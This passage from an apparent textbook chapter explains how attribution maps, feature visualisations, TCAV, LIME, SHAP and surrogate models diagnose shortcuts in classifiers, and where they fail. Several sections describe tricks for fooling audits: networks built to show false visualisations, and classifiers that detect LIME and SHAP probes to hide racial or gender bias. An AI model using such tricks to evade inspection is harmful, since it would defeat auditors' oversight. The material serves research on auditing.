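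4. Test the prediction on new inputs, including some for which the most plausible rival explanation predicts a different result.
5. If the diagnosis names a cause inside the network, change that cause and compare the effect with equally well-optimised changes elsewhere.
6. Compare the original and repaired networks on the same unseen inputs, and count the answers that the repair broke as well as those it fixed.
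7. Check for the opposite error, for damage to related knowledge and general abilities, and for changes that the main score doesn't measure. If the aim was to remove information, check whether further training brings it back.

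## What visualisation shows and what it misses

Researchers often get their first idea of what might be wrong with an image classifier from a picture. The two most common kinds are feature visualisations, which are artificial images that strongly activate a particular unit, and attribution maps, which mark the parts of one real image that mattered to one output. Both have helped researchers notice things they weren't looking for. But in controlled experiments, some pictures of each kind had little to do with what the network had learned.

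### Images that maximise a unit's activation

To visualise a unit, a researcher searches for the input that activates it most:

x* = arg max f(x)

Here f(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, and "arg max" means the image for which f is largest. The search usually starts from random noise. Each step calculates the gradient of f with respect to every pixel and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

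An image optimised only to activate a unit often looks like noise to a person, so researchers add penalties that favour more natural images. The image for a unit that responds to dogs might then be a collage of snouts and ears. The penalties make the image easier to interpret, but some of what people see in it then comes from the researcher's assumptions about natural images.

### Attribution maps

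The simplest attribution map is the size of the gradient of a class score F at each pixel:

M(x) = |∇F(x)|

A large value means that the score changes quickly as the pixel changes. These maps tend to be grainy. SmoothGrad makes them smoother by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added.

A gradient can also be zero at a pixel that matters. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to a brightness of 1 and then stays level. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is 0, although turning the pixel black would remove everything it had added to the score. Integrated gradients, another method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, often completely black, to the real image:

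Mᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. The attribution is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which equals what the pixel added. But the first factor is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network depends on its being black.

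Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit i in a layer receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the next layer, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, typically its activation times the connecting weight. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, the two units that made them get 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the original score. Variants of LRP, such as LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, differ in how they handle very small or negative contributions.

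### The watermark in the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success of attribution maps. It compares a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier, on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both were accurate on horses. LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but maps for the Fisher vector model concentrated on the lower left corner of certain images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, and nobody had noticed that these tags were a distinctive feature of horse pictures.

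The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision and had almost no effect on the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". The edits establish the diagnosis, but without the map, the researchers would have had little reason to examine that corner.

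Someone still has to look at the right map, and a fault that affects few images is easy to overlook. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, which shrinks the maps for a whole dataset to the same size and sorts them into clusters. For the Fisher vector model's horses, it produced four clusters: horse and rider, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting its maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make photographs square, which was usually plain blue when the picture showed an aeroplane in the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

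### The watermark retested

In the horse case, the map may have highlighted the tag because the model relied on it, or only because the tag is sharp-edged text, which a map might highlight in any model. The neural network's maps did not focus on the tag, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but the two models were of very different types.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training the same kind of convolutional network under three conditions. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, and added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, to half of each, or to none. For each condition, they trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data. The table gives the average chance, in per cent, that a network scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

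| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row performed much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the answer, so they had clearly learned to use it as a cue. Those in the second row had seen just as many watermarks but performed about equally well on all three tests. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the first group's maps.

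Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, for every test image with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods. The ratio was typically about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The difference between networks that had learned the watermark as a cue and networks that had seen it on half the images in each class explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was consistently a little higher for networks that had learned the cue, but the difference was far too small for someone to notice by looking at individual maps.

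The ratio was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The maps may still be correct, because the bottom row of the table suggests that an unfamiliar watermark disturbed these networks' scores.

Pixels can also matter to a network without being a shortcut. Suppose a watermark brightens part of a dog's ear. A network could estimate the brightening from the part of the watermark that lies on a plain background, then subtract it. The background pixels would affect the answer even though they contain no information about the animal. A correction that made the network ignore them could therefore make it less accurate. Clark and colleagues call such features suppressors. But suppression can't be the main explanation here, because networks that had never seen a watermark could not have learned to subtract one.

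Their preferred explanation is that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve the network, gave similar pictures. They also repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The networks performed as well as before, but LRP-ε and a method called Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated gradients did the same for the two groups of networks that had trained on watermarks. Its formula suggests why, since it multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and the baseline. If the baseline is zero, a white watermark gets a large factor under one encoding and a small one under the other, although the choice of encoding should not affect a diagnosis.

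In a second experiment, with animals and vehicles, the shortcut was the brightness of the whole image. Four of the five methods again assigned more importance to brightness when the test images were brighter, regardless of how the network had been trained. The exception was deconvolution, an older method that projects a network's activity back onto the image. Its maps responded to changes in brightness only in networks that had learned brightness as a cue. It did not make this distinction with the watermarks, so this result is weak grounds for preferring it.

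The study used one standard network design and the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether each pixel counted for or against an answer, which may have hidden some differences. Still, the result removes the usual reason for trusting a map with a bright patch over a watermark, because the map would probably have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing from watermarks.

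### Faults that the user does not expect

Clark and colleagues knew where to look, but developers often don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is, in an earlier study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate the age group of a child's bones from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify breeds of dog. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

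They checked that each network really had the intended fault by adding the signal to images that the network had not assigned to that class. They called a network faulty if this switched the answer to the class more than 85% of the time, and healthy if none of the signals did so more than 10% of the time. They then compared attribution maps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

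| Measure | Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | Faulty network on images with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65 to 0.67; guided backpropagation 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.21; guided backpropagation 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (lower is better) | Faulty and healthy networks on images without the signal | 0.35 to 0.39; guided backpropagation 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.29; guided backpropagation 0.64 |
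| False alarm (lower is better) | Faulty and healthy networks on images with the signal | 0.51 to 0.55; guided backpropagation 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.49; guided backpropagation 0.51 |

The ranges cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, is listed separately because its results were so different.

All four methods found the hospital tag fairly well when it was in the image, and none found the blur. But the healthy network's maps also highlighted the tag. Their similarity to the ideal map for the faulty network was between 0.46 and 0.61, not far below the faulty network's own scores. Clark and colleagues later found a similar pattern with watermarks.

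The cause-for-concern measure represents a user who has only ordinary images without the signal. Guided backpropagation gave such similar maps for the two networks that this user would have no reason to suspect a fault. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other methods don't reveal the fault either, but a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so those maps did differ. However, two healthy networks can also produce somewhat different maps, and a user rarely has a healthy copy of the network for comparison. Such a difference also doesn't identify a hospital tag as the cause.

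### Testing a network for a named concept

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses. To test for hospital tags, the user collects images with tags and images without them, and records a layer's activations on both. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and its weights θ give the direction in the layer that stands for "tag". For each image of the class in question, the method then calculates

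sensitivity = ∇F(h) · θ

where h is the layer's activations and F is the class score. A positive value means that a small step towards "tag" would raise the score. For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. Because a direction can score high by accident, Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times and tested whether the result was statistically significant.

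TCAV is closer to diagnosis than an attribution map, because the user states a property in advance and the score can contradict it. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the network's reliance on the first two but missed the blur. It did not raise false alarms for healthy networks. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the scores of faulty and healthy networks were too similar to tell apart. A user who doesn't think to test for hospital tags therefore gets no warning from the concepts they do test.

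### What people concluded from the explanations

Even a flawed explanation might help a careful person, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

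| Explanation | Not warned, healthy network | Not warned, faulty network | Warned, healthy network | Warned, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every type of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3 among people who had not been warned, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so these participants were undecided about the faulty network. The influential training images, found with influence functions, also lowered the rating of the healthy network to 3, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

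The faulty network's median rating was below the midpoint only among people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores. Among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, a warning made no difference to the median. The ratings are fairly noisy, however. People who had been warned but saw no explanation gave the faulty network a higher median rating than the healthy one.

### Feature visualisations that show something else

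Another weakness of feature visualisation is that its picture comes from an input the network would never encounter in normal use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualisations show whatever the builder wants.

They started with a classifier called Inception-V1 and chose two of its output units, one for feathers (F) and one for doughnuts (D). They then added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 if the input is a natural photograph and 0 if it is part of a feature visualisation. This is an easy distinction, because a visualisation looks artificial at every stage from the initial noise to the final picture. The remaining units combine these signals, in effect as follows:

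B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a number so large that subtracting it makes B or C zero. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F, which means the new unit A responds to feathers, as the original did. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D, and the search for the image that most activates A produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualisations of all the output units in this way, and with a small change could make them show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique, which needs no separate classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy.

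A company could use such a trick to hide something from an auditor if it knew which visualisation method the auditor would use. Most developers don't sabotage their own networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified Inception-V1. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in each layer on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

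Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. Suppose someone knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and wants to predict its activation on a new image. Guessing halfway between the two extremes can be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

and no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for every neural network. The reason is that for any unit, one can construct another with the same extremes that behaves very differently in between. The pictures would be identical, so nobody could tell from them which unit they had.

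This worst-case result shows that visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable, but they may be more reliable for units produced by ordinary training than for the ones in the proof. The similarity test is more relevant to practice, although it covers only one visualisation method on the output units of one network. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis, and suggest combining it with other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit.

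### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Their advice fits the horse case, where a map led to the hypothesis and edited photographs confirmed it. A picture that is often misleading can still be useful for exploration if the hypotheses it prompts are quick to test. Cutting a tag out of a photograph takes minutes, so a few false leads waste little time. Missing a fault is the more serious risk, because if the maps don't highlight a blurred background, for instance, nobody will think to test for it.

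Interactive tools make it easier to compare pictures of many inputs. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed one such tool, *ACTIVIS*, with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook and installed it on the company's machine learning platform. It displays a layer's activity as a grid, with a column for each neuron and a row for each input or the average of a group of inputs. Users can define groups by any feature of the data, such as the topic of an article, and see whether the groups' activity patterns differ.

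Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user who trains a network to sort questions into six types. The network labels many questions that ask for a number, such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", as requests for a description. The user notices that these often begin with "What is", so she groups all the questions that start this way, but finds no clear pattern in the network's activity for them. She suspects that the network hasn't learned to distinguish the different purposes of "What is" questions, and trains new models that use longer phrases. Her suspicion is reasonable, but a scattered pattern in a grid is weak evidence for it. She could test it more directly by rewording the questions. If the network classifies "How wide is a golf ball?" correctly but not the original, the opening words are probably part of the problem.

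### Attribution maps over whole datasets

Another response is to replace the person who inspects the maps with a calculation over all of them. SpRAy was an early example, but it groups maps mainly by position, so a watermark that appears in a different corner of each image would end up in several clusters. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this by averaging over named parts of the image. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to "eyes", "mane" or "watermark", and the method calculates

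importance of a part = |sum of the attributions of its pixels / number of its pixels|

It collects these values for all the images in a Segment Attribution Table, which lists the parts that matter most.

To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some zebra images. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra images had one. Even at 25%, adding watermarks to all the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, although the change reached 50 points with the strongest shortcuts.

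This seems to conflict with the finding that training has almost no effect on the importance of a watermark. One possible reason is that Clark and colleagues removed the minus signs before averaging, whereas Hinns and Martens removed them afterwards. If four pixels along an edge have attributions of 3, −3, 2 and −2, the average is 2.5 by the first method and 0 by the second. Averaging first could therefore cancel much of the response to sharp edges and keep the part that consistently favours one class. The shortcut was also stronger in this experiment, because a watermark always meant a zebra. Hinns and Martens did not train networks with watermarks on both animals, so it's unclear whether their tables would give a false alarm for a watermark that carries no information.

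The method also depends on which parts the researchers name. In this test, "watermark" was one of 12 parts they had asked the segmentation model to find. If they had left it off the list, it would not have appeared in the table.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method called OSCAR that doesn't need named parts. It tests whether a network uses a sensitive attribute, such as gender, as a shortcut. Suppose the network under examination recognises blond hair. The researchers train two more networks, one that recognises blond hair from data balanced by gender and one that recognises gender. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their typical importance to each network. The main measure is the partial correlation between the rankings of the tested network (T) and the gender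 network (G), after allowing for the balanced network (B):

r(T, G | B) = (r_TG − r_TB × r_GB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_GB²))

If T and G correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.5 with B, the partial correlation between T and G is (0.8 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73. Controlling for the balanced network should remove much of what all three maps share, including a general preference for conspicuous parts of the image. This makes the method less vulnerable to the problem that Clark and colleagues describe.

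Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on CelebA, chest X-rays and brain scans, using networks trained on data in which the answer almost always matched the person's sex. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. When they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlations fell to around zero for chest X-rays and below zero for CelebA, which is good evidence that the measure responds to the shortcut. In contrast, a probe predicted sex about equally well from the activity of the biased and balanced CelebA networks, so its accuracy would not have shown which networks had the shortcut.

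OSCAR's result is a testable claim with a p-value, which makes it much closer to a diagnosis than a single map. But it is still a correlation between maps, and the method requires labels for the sensitive attribute, enough data to train a balanced network, and images that show roughly the same thing in the same region. Achara and colleagues moved towards a causal test by weakening the identified regions in test images, which improved accuracy for the worst-affected group.

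### Maps combined with counterfactual edits

A method can also make the edit itself, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by hand. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, present Counterfactual Modality Attribution for classifiers that take both an image and a text, such as an X-ray and a patient's report. It searches for small changes to both that alter the answer, then puts back the original image, the original text or both. If v is the score (in log-odds) of the original answer, the contributions are

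image = v(original image, changed text) − v(both changed)

text = v(changed image, original text) − v(both changed)

interaction = v(both original) − v(original image, changed text) − v(changed image, original text) + v(both changed)

Suppose the score is 4 with the original image and text, 3 with only the original image, −1 with only the original text and −2 with neither. The image contributes 3 + 2 = 5, the text −1 + 2 = 1 and the interaction 4 − 3 + 1 − 2 = 0. The method compares these three numbers with those of a reference group of inputs and flags any input with an unusual pattern. A reviewer can then look at the edit that changed the answer.

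Hasić and colleagues tested this by planting shortcuts in two sets of inputs. The first set paired handwritten digits with short text records, and the shortcut was either a small mark in the corner of the image or a line in the text. The second paired chest X-rays with reports, and the shortcut was a hospital marker in the image. They kept only cases where the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence. The review threshold sets how unusual a pattern must be before the method flags it, and a higher threshold flags more inputs.

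| Inputs | Shortcut | Flagged at a threshold of 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits | Mark in the image | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Line in the text | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays | None (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| X-rays | Marker in the image | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

The edits located the shortcuts well. Removing the corner mark from a picture of a 7 changed the model's answer from 0 to 7, while changing only the text had no effect. An existing method, InterSHAP, detected the shortcut cases about equally well but doesn't locate the evidence or produce edits, so the edits are the more important advance.

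The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each comes from only 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray inputs. If the true rate were one in ten, 10 inputs would still produce no false alarms about a third of the time. The shortcuts were also rare by design, affecting 2% of the digit inputs and 6% of the X-rays, so reliance on them was unusual. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may go undetected. If a classifier used the wrong evidence on most inputs, as the lipstick classifier did, that would be its normal pattern and would not stand out as unusual.

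## What surrogate models show and what they miss

To test a network by editing an input by hand, someone must first have a suspicion about it, and each edit tests only one. A surrogate model can suggest what to test, and it can be fitted to the network's answers without access to the network's weights or activations.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a separate surrogate for each answer it explains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For a photograph, it proceeds as follows:

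1. Divide the photograph into regions of similar, neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies and grey out a random selection of regions in each.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Weight the copies so that those most like the original count most.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible, using only a few of the regions.

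In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the network's score for a copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which regions are visible in it. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If σ is 1, a copy at a distance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 1 gets 0.37. Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out regions.

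Take a photograph of a husky with just two regions, the animal and the snow around it, and a network that gives these scores for "wolf":

| Visible regions | Score for "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Animal and snow | 0.9 |
| Animal only | 0.2 |
| Snow only | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The surrogate that fits these scores is

score = 0.1 + 0.1 × animal + 0.7 × snow

where "animal" and "snow" are 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it isn't. It fits all four scores exactly, so the weighting makes no difference here. The snow has seven times the weight of the animal, which suggests a shortcut.

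Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's explanations on 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, then showed the students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and 3 trusted the classifier. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not most of it.

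LIME also exposed an unplanted fault in a classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with a test accuracy of 94%. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, almost always in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier with many such words removed. It was less accurate on the original test set (88.6%) but more accurate on new web pages about the two subjects (69.0% against 57.3%).

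People with no training in machine learning could usually tell which classifier would do better on new pages after seeing LIME's explanations for six posts. They also did well, though not as well, with a cruder method that removes the most influential words until the classifier's prediction changes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from running the classifier on altered inputs, which doesn't require a surrogate.

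### Causes that LIME leaves out

LIME only hides parts of the input, so it can't reveal the effect of something the input doesn't contain. Greying out regions of a photograph of a clean stop sign, for example, never adds a yellow sticker. If a trojan makes the network misread stop signs with that sticker, the surrogate for the clean photograph may be perfectly accurate and still give no hint of the trojan.

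Even when the sticker is in the photograph, it has to be in a separate region from the sign. If one region contains both, the surrogate assigns the weight to the whole region, and a reader will probably conclude that the network is relying on the sign, as it should. Smaller regions reduce this problem, but they require more copies of the photograph and make the explanation harder to read. Some causes don't correspond to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which can't be explained by showing or hiding regions.

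A linear surrogate also can't represent a cue that works only in combination with another. Suppose the network scores "wolf" at 0.9 if it sees both the animal and the snow, and at 0.1 otherwise. With equal weights on all four copies, the best linear fit is

score = −0.1 + 0.4 × animal + 0.4 × snow

which is wrong by 0.2 on every copy. It implies that hiding the snow in the full photograph would lower the score by 0.4, but the score would actually fall by 0.8. A poor fit is at least a warning, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting it with the explanation. The random choice of copies can also change the weights from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

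### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also divides a score among the parts of an input, but it starts from a formula rather than from a best fit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players. The value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

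where M is the number of parts, the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and f(S) is the network's score when it knows only those parts. This amounts to revealing the parts one by one and recording how much the score changes when part i appears, averaged over all possible orders.

In the shortcut example, revealing the snow adds 0.7 whether or not the animal is already visible, so the snow's value is 0.7, the same as LIME's weight. In the example where the network needs both the snow and the animal, revealing the snow adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. The values for the snow and the animal, plus the starting score of 0.1, add up to exactly 0.9, whereas LIME's surrogate gave 0.7 for the same photograph.

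Lundberg and Lee prove that only these values meet three conditions. The values must add up to the network's score, an absent part must get zero, and a part's value must not fall if the network changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These conditions don't guarantee that the values are easy to interpret. Someone who reads the 0.4 in the second example as the effect of removing the snow will be just as wrong with SHAP as with LIME.

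With 20 parts there are over a million combinations, so researchers estimate the values from a sample. One way, Kernel SHAP, does fit a linear model, but with the weight

(M − 1) / [(number of combinations of the same size) × s × (M − s)]

for a combination with s visible parts. With four parts, a combination has a weight of 0.25 if one or three parts are visible and 0.125 if two are. A copy with almost everything hidden therefore counts as much as one with almost everything visible, whereas LIME favours copies close to the original.

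SHAP also needs a definition of "not knowing" a part. It usually replaces the part with values from other examples, and unless it accounts for how the parts are related, this can produce absurd combinations, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of credit history.

### Trees and additive models that copy a whole network

A global surrogate approximates the network on all its inputs. To build a simple one, a researcher records the network's predictions for a large dataset and trains a decision tree on them instead of the correct labels. The tree's first split might be on whether snow fills most of the image, which would suggest that the network uses a shortcut across the dataset and not just in one photograph.

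Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), who also ran the lipstick study that year, built surrogates of this kind in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, using the networks' internal activity as well as their outputs. They first retrained each network so that the filters in its last convolutional layer tended to respond to single parts of an animal, such as the head. They then used gradients to write each image's score as a weighted sum of the filters' activity, much as in the lipstick study. Finally, they built a tree by merging images with similar weights into groups, and those groups into larger ones.

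The table shows their results for VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on six kinds of animal. The network's own accuracy was 95.4%. The match compares each filter's contribution according to the tree with its contribution in the network, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Level of the tree | Average number of groups | Accuracy | Match with the network's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3.8 | 94.2% | 0.22 |
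| 10th | 59.0 | 90.1% | 0.36 |
| 100th | 361.5 | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Single images | One per image | 88.2% | 1.00 |

The second level is the easiest to read and comes closest to the network's accuracy, so someone choosing a surrogate by accuracy would pick it. But it gives the worst account of how the network uses its filters. (The perfect match in the last row is automatic, because each image keeps its own weights.)

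The additive explainer that Chen and colleagues trained for animals and faces had a similar problem. When trained only to copy the network's scores, it relied on too few concepts. The researchers measured how much each part of a dog contributed by switching off the filters for that part. The explainer's average error was 0.164, as a share of the network's typical score, and fell to 0.089 with their correction. The problem could not be seen from its accuracy. For VGG-16, the uncorrected explainer was right on 96.7% of images, compared with 95.6% for the corrected explainer and 95.4% for the network itself.

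An explainer that is more accurate than the network is a bad sign in a diagnosis. The explainer must be right and the network wrong on at least 1.3% of images, so it fails to reproduce some of the errors that the diagnosis is meant to explain.

### Fidelity

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, or how closely it agrees with the network:

fidelity = (inputs on which both give the same answer) / (all inputs tested)

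Fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong, whereas accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer. A surrogate can have very high fidelity and still miss an important fault in the network. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 photographs of road signs, 40 of which show a stop sign with a yellow sticker. If the network classifies all 40 as speed limit signs, the surrogate classifies them as stop signs, and the two agree on everything else, fidelity is 99.6%. It would be 100% if the test set contained no signs with stickers.

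As with accuracy, it helps to calculate fidelity separately for each slice, and to look at the inputs on which the two models disagree. In this example, those are exactly the inputs that trigger the trojan, but they will only show up if the data includes inputs with the stickers.

Even if a surrogate matched all of a model's outputs, that would not show that it uses the same evidence. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. Rudin argues that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not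 use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear surrogate could then use race to compensate for a nonlinear relationship that it can't represent. The surrogate was therefore poor evidence of how COMPAS worked, although COMPAS may still be unfair.

### A biased model with an innocent explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how the developer of a biased model could make its explanations look harmless. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they wrote a rule that decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. They built a classifier that followed this rule on real records but relied on an irrelevant feature when it detected the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. The artificial records are fairly easy to detect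 because changing features at random produces unrealistic combinations.

Slack and colleagues built separate classifiers to deceive LIME and SHAP. The table gives results with one irrelevant feature, for records they had held back.

| Dataset | LIME's explanation shifted away from race or gender | SHAP's explanation shifted away from race or gender | Decisions of the SHAP version that still followed the biased rule |
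|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to deceive LIME followed the biased rule in every case, so hiding the bias changed none of its decisions. SHAP was harder to deceive. With two irrelevant features, the deception removed race from first place in the explanations for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities, and the versions built to deceive SHAP departed from the biased rule in up to a quarter of their decisions.

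Slack and colleagues tested simple rules applied to tables of data, not image networks. The defaults of both methods have also received years of attention since then, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this particular deception. The underlying weakness also affects honest developers, because few networks have been trained on photographs with half the regions greyed out. Their scores on such copies may reflect their response to grey patches more than their response to ordinary photographs.

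On real records, the classifier built to deceive LIME gave one decision to every African American defendant and the opposite decision to everyone else. An auditor could have found this bias without any explanation, simply by counting the decisions for each group. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues more generally that testing the decisions directly is usually better when the provider of an explanation has an interest in the result.

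### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that for decisions with serious consequences, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models that are interpretable by design. Part of her argument is that if a surrogate agrees with a model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of them. The user also has to check two models for faults instead of one.

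She also disputes that an interpretable model must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet it is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. But interpreting the results helped her team correct mistakes in the data and improve predictions considerably.

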